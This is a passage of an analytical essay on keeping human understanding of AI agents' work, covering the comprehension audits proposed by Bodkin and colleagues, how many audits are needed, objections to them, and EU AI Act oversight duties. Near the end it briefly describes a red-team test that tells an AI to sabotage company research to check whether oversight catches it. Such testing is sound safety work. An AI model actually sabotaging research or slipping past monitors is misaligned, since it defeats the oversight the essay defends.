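Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules. To keep active status, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every year, all licensed operators must take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

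A software company could copy this by letting engineers approve changes to payment code only if they have traced, say, three faults without an AI agent in the past quarter.

The rules show that regular checks are feasible, but counting how often people practise can miss a skill that has faded. A pilot who has made three landings may still struggle to keep track of her position without a map, as some pilots did in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. Tests have a similar limit. The copilots of flight 447 had practised stalls only at low altitude and when they expected the warning.

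Operators and pilots also work with systems that change slowly, so examiners can reuse their questions. Agents may rewrite half of the refund service before anyone finishes writing an exam on it. Bodkin and colleagues add that the principles behind reactors are well understood, while those behind modern AI are not. An exam for people who build AI therefore has to cover their latest work and allow for what nobody knows.

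### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose such an exam for leading AI companies. Auditors first spend time inside the company learning its systems. They then choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new training method. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

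The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or because proxies such as sparse review comments suggest that nobody looked closely. They study the code, design documents and results before telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company must treat the contribution as if it had failed until the meeting takes place.

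The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the work does, why the contributors designed it that way and how it can fail. The contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they approved the work. How much the contributors need to know depends on the subject.

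| Depth | What contributors must show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Thorough answers | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; how and why the team made its choices |
| Familiarity | Good knowledge and careful consideration | Main findings; analysis of results |
| Limited | No more than the industry as a whole understands | The inner workings of models; root causes of their behaviour |

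At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. This suits teamwork, but a team could pass with one person who understands the design and another who understands the code, even if neither could trace a fault that involves both.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the contributors show that they understand the work. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

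The paper includes two fictional examples. In one, a team answers questions about the overall design well but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because its members understand what they put off. Auditors can therefore pass poor work, so the company still needs other checks on quality.

### How many audits a company needs

If a share *f* of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen audit finds no failure with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* audits all find none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The number of audits needed for a probability *P* of finding at least one failure is therefore

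*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. Bodkin and colleagues consider that a modest number for one quarter of a year.

Their calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, *f* falls from 25% to 15%, and they need 29 audits.

| Contributions that would fail | 90% chance, auditors recognise every failure | 99% chance, auditors recognise every failure | 90% chance, auditors recognise 60% | 99% chance, auditors recognise 60% |
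|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 76 | 152 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 38 | 75 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 15 | 29 |

A small audit programme can detect a widespread loss of understanding but will often miss an early one. If 17 random audits find no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, or 27% if auditors recognise only 60% of failures.

Auditors can also fail people who understand their work. If they wrongly fail 5% of good contributions, a company whose staff understand everything has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. Such a failure would halt a release needlessly, so a fast appeal matters. A single failure is weak evidence of a wider problem, and the company should look at the failure rate over several quarters before drawing conclusions about all its staff.

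### Objections to the audits

Contributors could cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to prevent this, and auditors can compare the answers with records made at the time. But an agent can explain a large piece of code in an evening, and a contributor could memorise much of the explanation.

A trial could measure how well cramming works. The company would send the auditors a few teams that had never worked on the contribution and had only the notice period to study it, without saying which teams these were. If the auditors passed half of them, short notice would not be enough. The trial would also give a realistic figure to replace the 60%.

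A harder problem is that someone may explain the work well but be unable to repair it. The engineer could describe the refund queue perfectly and still freeze when customers are being paid twice. The auditors ask how the work can fail, but contributors never have to find or fix a fault. Lin and colleagues include planted bugs among their checks, and auditors could add one to the meeting. This would make each audit longer, but it would test whether contributors can make the kind of repair needed in an outage.

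The auditors may also depend on the company they are auditing, which may pay them or control whether they can return next year. Bodkin and colleagues recommend that companies not choose their own auditors, and would prefer a legal requirement. They acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise and that most rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

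The audit meetings would take little time. A pilot of 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. People would need more time than this to understand agents' work well enough to pass. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described Anthropic in July 2026 as being at a stage where people manage automated development only by exception. A team that works this way might fail the questions about how its software behaves. The company would then have to slow down while people read. The audit is meant to have this effect, but it also gives a company in a race a strong reason to weaken the audit.

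Staff may also become scapegoats if managers push them to delegate more and then blame them for not understanding the result. Bodkin and colleagues would grade the team as a whole, make an executive responsible for fixing a failure, and keep the results out of performance reviews. These are good rules, but one team's failure may halt a release that hundreds of people are waiting for, and no rule can stop them from resenting that team. Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility should move to whoever arranged the work so that understanding it was impossible, which would often be a manager.

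Bodkin and colleagues say that the audits lack real-world testing and that the grading criteria are immature. Their proposed pilot wouldn't halt any releases. One of its goals is for auditors who grade separately to agree on at least 90% of topics. This is less demanding than it sounds, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would still agree about 90% of the time. They also concede that if a pilot finds few gaps, it can't show whether the staff understand their work or the audits miss gaps in their understanding. Including teams known not to understand the work would help distinguish between these explanations.

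### Checklists and tests under Article 14

No law yet requires audits like these, but the EU's AI Act addresses whether people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, understand them. Article 14, as quoted by Langer and colleagues, requires providers to supply these systems in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand them, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Gan and Gan note that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that the Act doesn't specify how people should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

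These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

An employer could complete a compliance checklist by showing that its overseers attended a training course, even if they would miss every error planted in a test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can justify its choices afterwards. They also point out that uncertainty about the rules could discourage small companies from using AI at all.

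One proposal is to test people's performance only when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but a company with poor oversight can easily pass the checklist because everyone attended the course. It would be better to also test a random sample of companies that pass. Regulators would then learn how often these companies have overseers who can catch errors, and could decide how much to rely on the checklist.

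Someone would also have to decide when to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues mention updates to the AI and changes of staff as possible times to do so. The skill-decay studies are a reason to also test at fixed intervals, since an overseer can get worse while the system and the staff stay the same.

### Which knowledge people can give up

Some people would object that losing skills is ordinary specialisation. Most programmers can't write the machine code their programs become, and they are better programmers because they spent the time on something else. Lin and colleagues don't oppose this kind of delegation, as long as people can still govern the result.

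The comparison with machine code is fair, but compilers, which produce that code, follow fixed rules, and specialists understand them. A company that lets agents write its refund service may have no specialist to call. Its engineers can more safely forget something if a colleague knows it and is easy to reach, or if a mistake would be obvious and do little harm. By that standard, they can forget how to format a refund email, but they should still know what happens when the bank replies late.

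Park and colleagues tested the specialisation argument by adding a second skill to their model. People's overall capability rose modestly when they spent the time they saved on a skill that AI couldn't yet match, but both skills collapsed once AI became capable at both. They conclude that specialisation only delays the decline. This conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions, because people in the model have no third skill to learn and tend to delegate whatever AI does better. But it is a fair warning to engineers who have moved from writing code to reviewing it, since agents can now review code too.

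The stronger objection is that AI review could replace human understanding. An AI reviewer can read every line of a change at any hour. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the rate of reverts didn't rise. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved AI review adequate, and that even groups trying to fully automate AI research acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem.

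That reply holds AI reviewers to a standard that human reviewers don't meet either. It would be fairer to compare combinations of reviewers by how many serious errors they let through. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95 of every 100 errors and the engineer usually catches 60%. If she catches the same share of the five that the AI missed, two get through. But the AI may have missed those five because they look right, in which case she may miss them too. A company should therefore test her on errors that its AI reviewers have missed. If people who do well in comprehension audits catch no more of those errors than anyone else, their understanding isn't helping them find bugs.

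AI reviewers should have to pass a test too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company tells an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its oversight systems catch the sabotage.

Even an AI reviewer that missed nothing would leave some decisions to people. When the bank doesn't reply, the refund service has to risk either paying a customer twice or not paying her at all. The company has to choose between those risks, and a reviewer can then check that the code follows its choice. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand what she is approving. Their argument doesn't depend on people being better than AI at finding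 errors.

It is a good argument for knowing what a system is for, what it may do and what happens when it fails. It is a weaker argument for knowing in detail how the code works, which contributors must also show to pass a comprehension audit. An experiment could help settle how much detail people need. Researchers would have two groups of engineers stop and repair a failing service, one group able to answer only the design questions and the other also able to answer the questions about the code. If both groups did equally well, auditors could drop the questions about the code, and staff would have much less to read.
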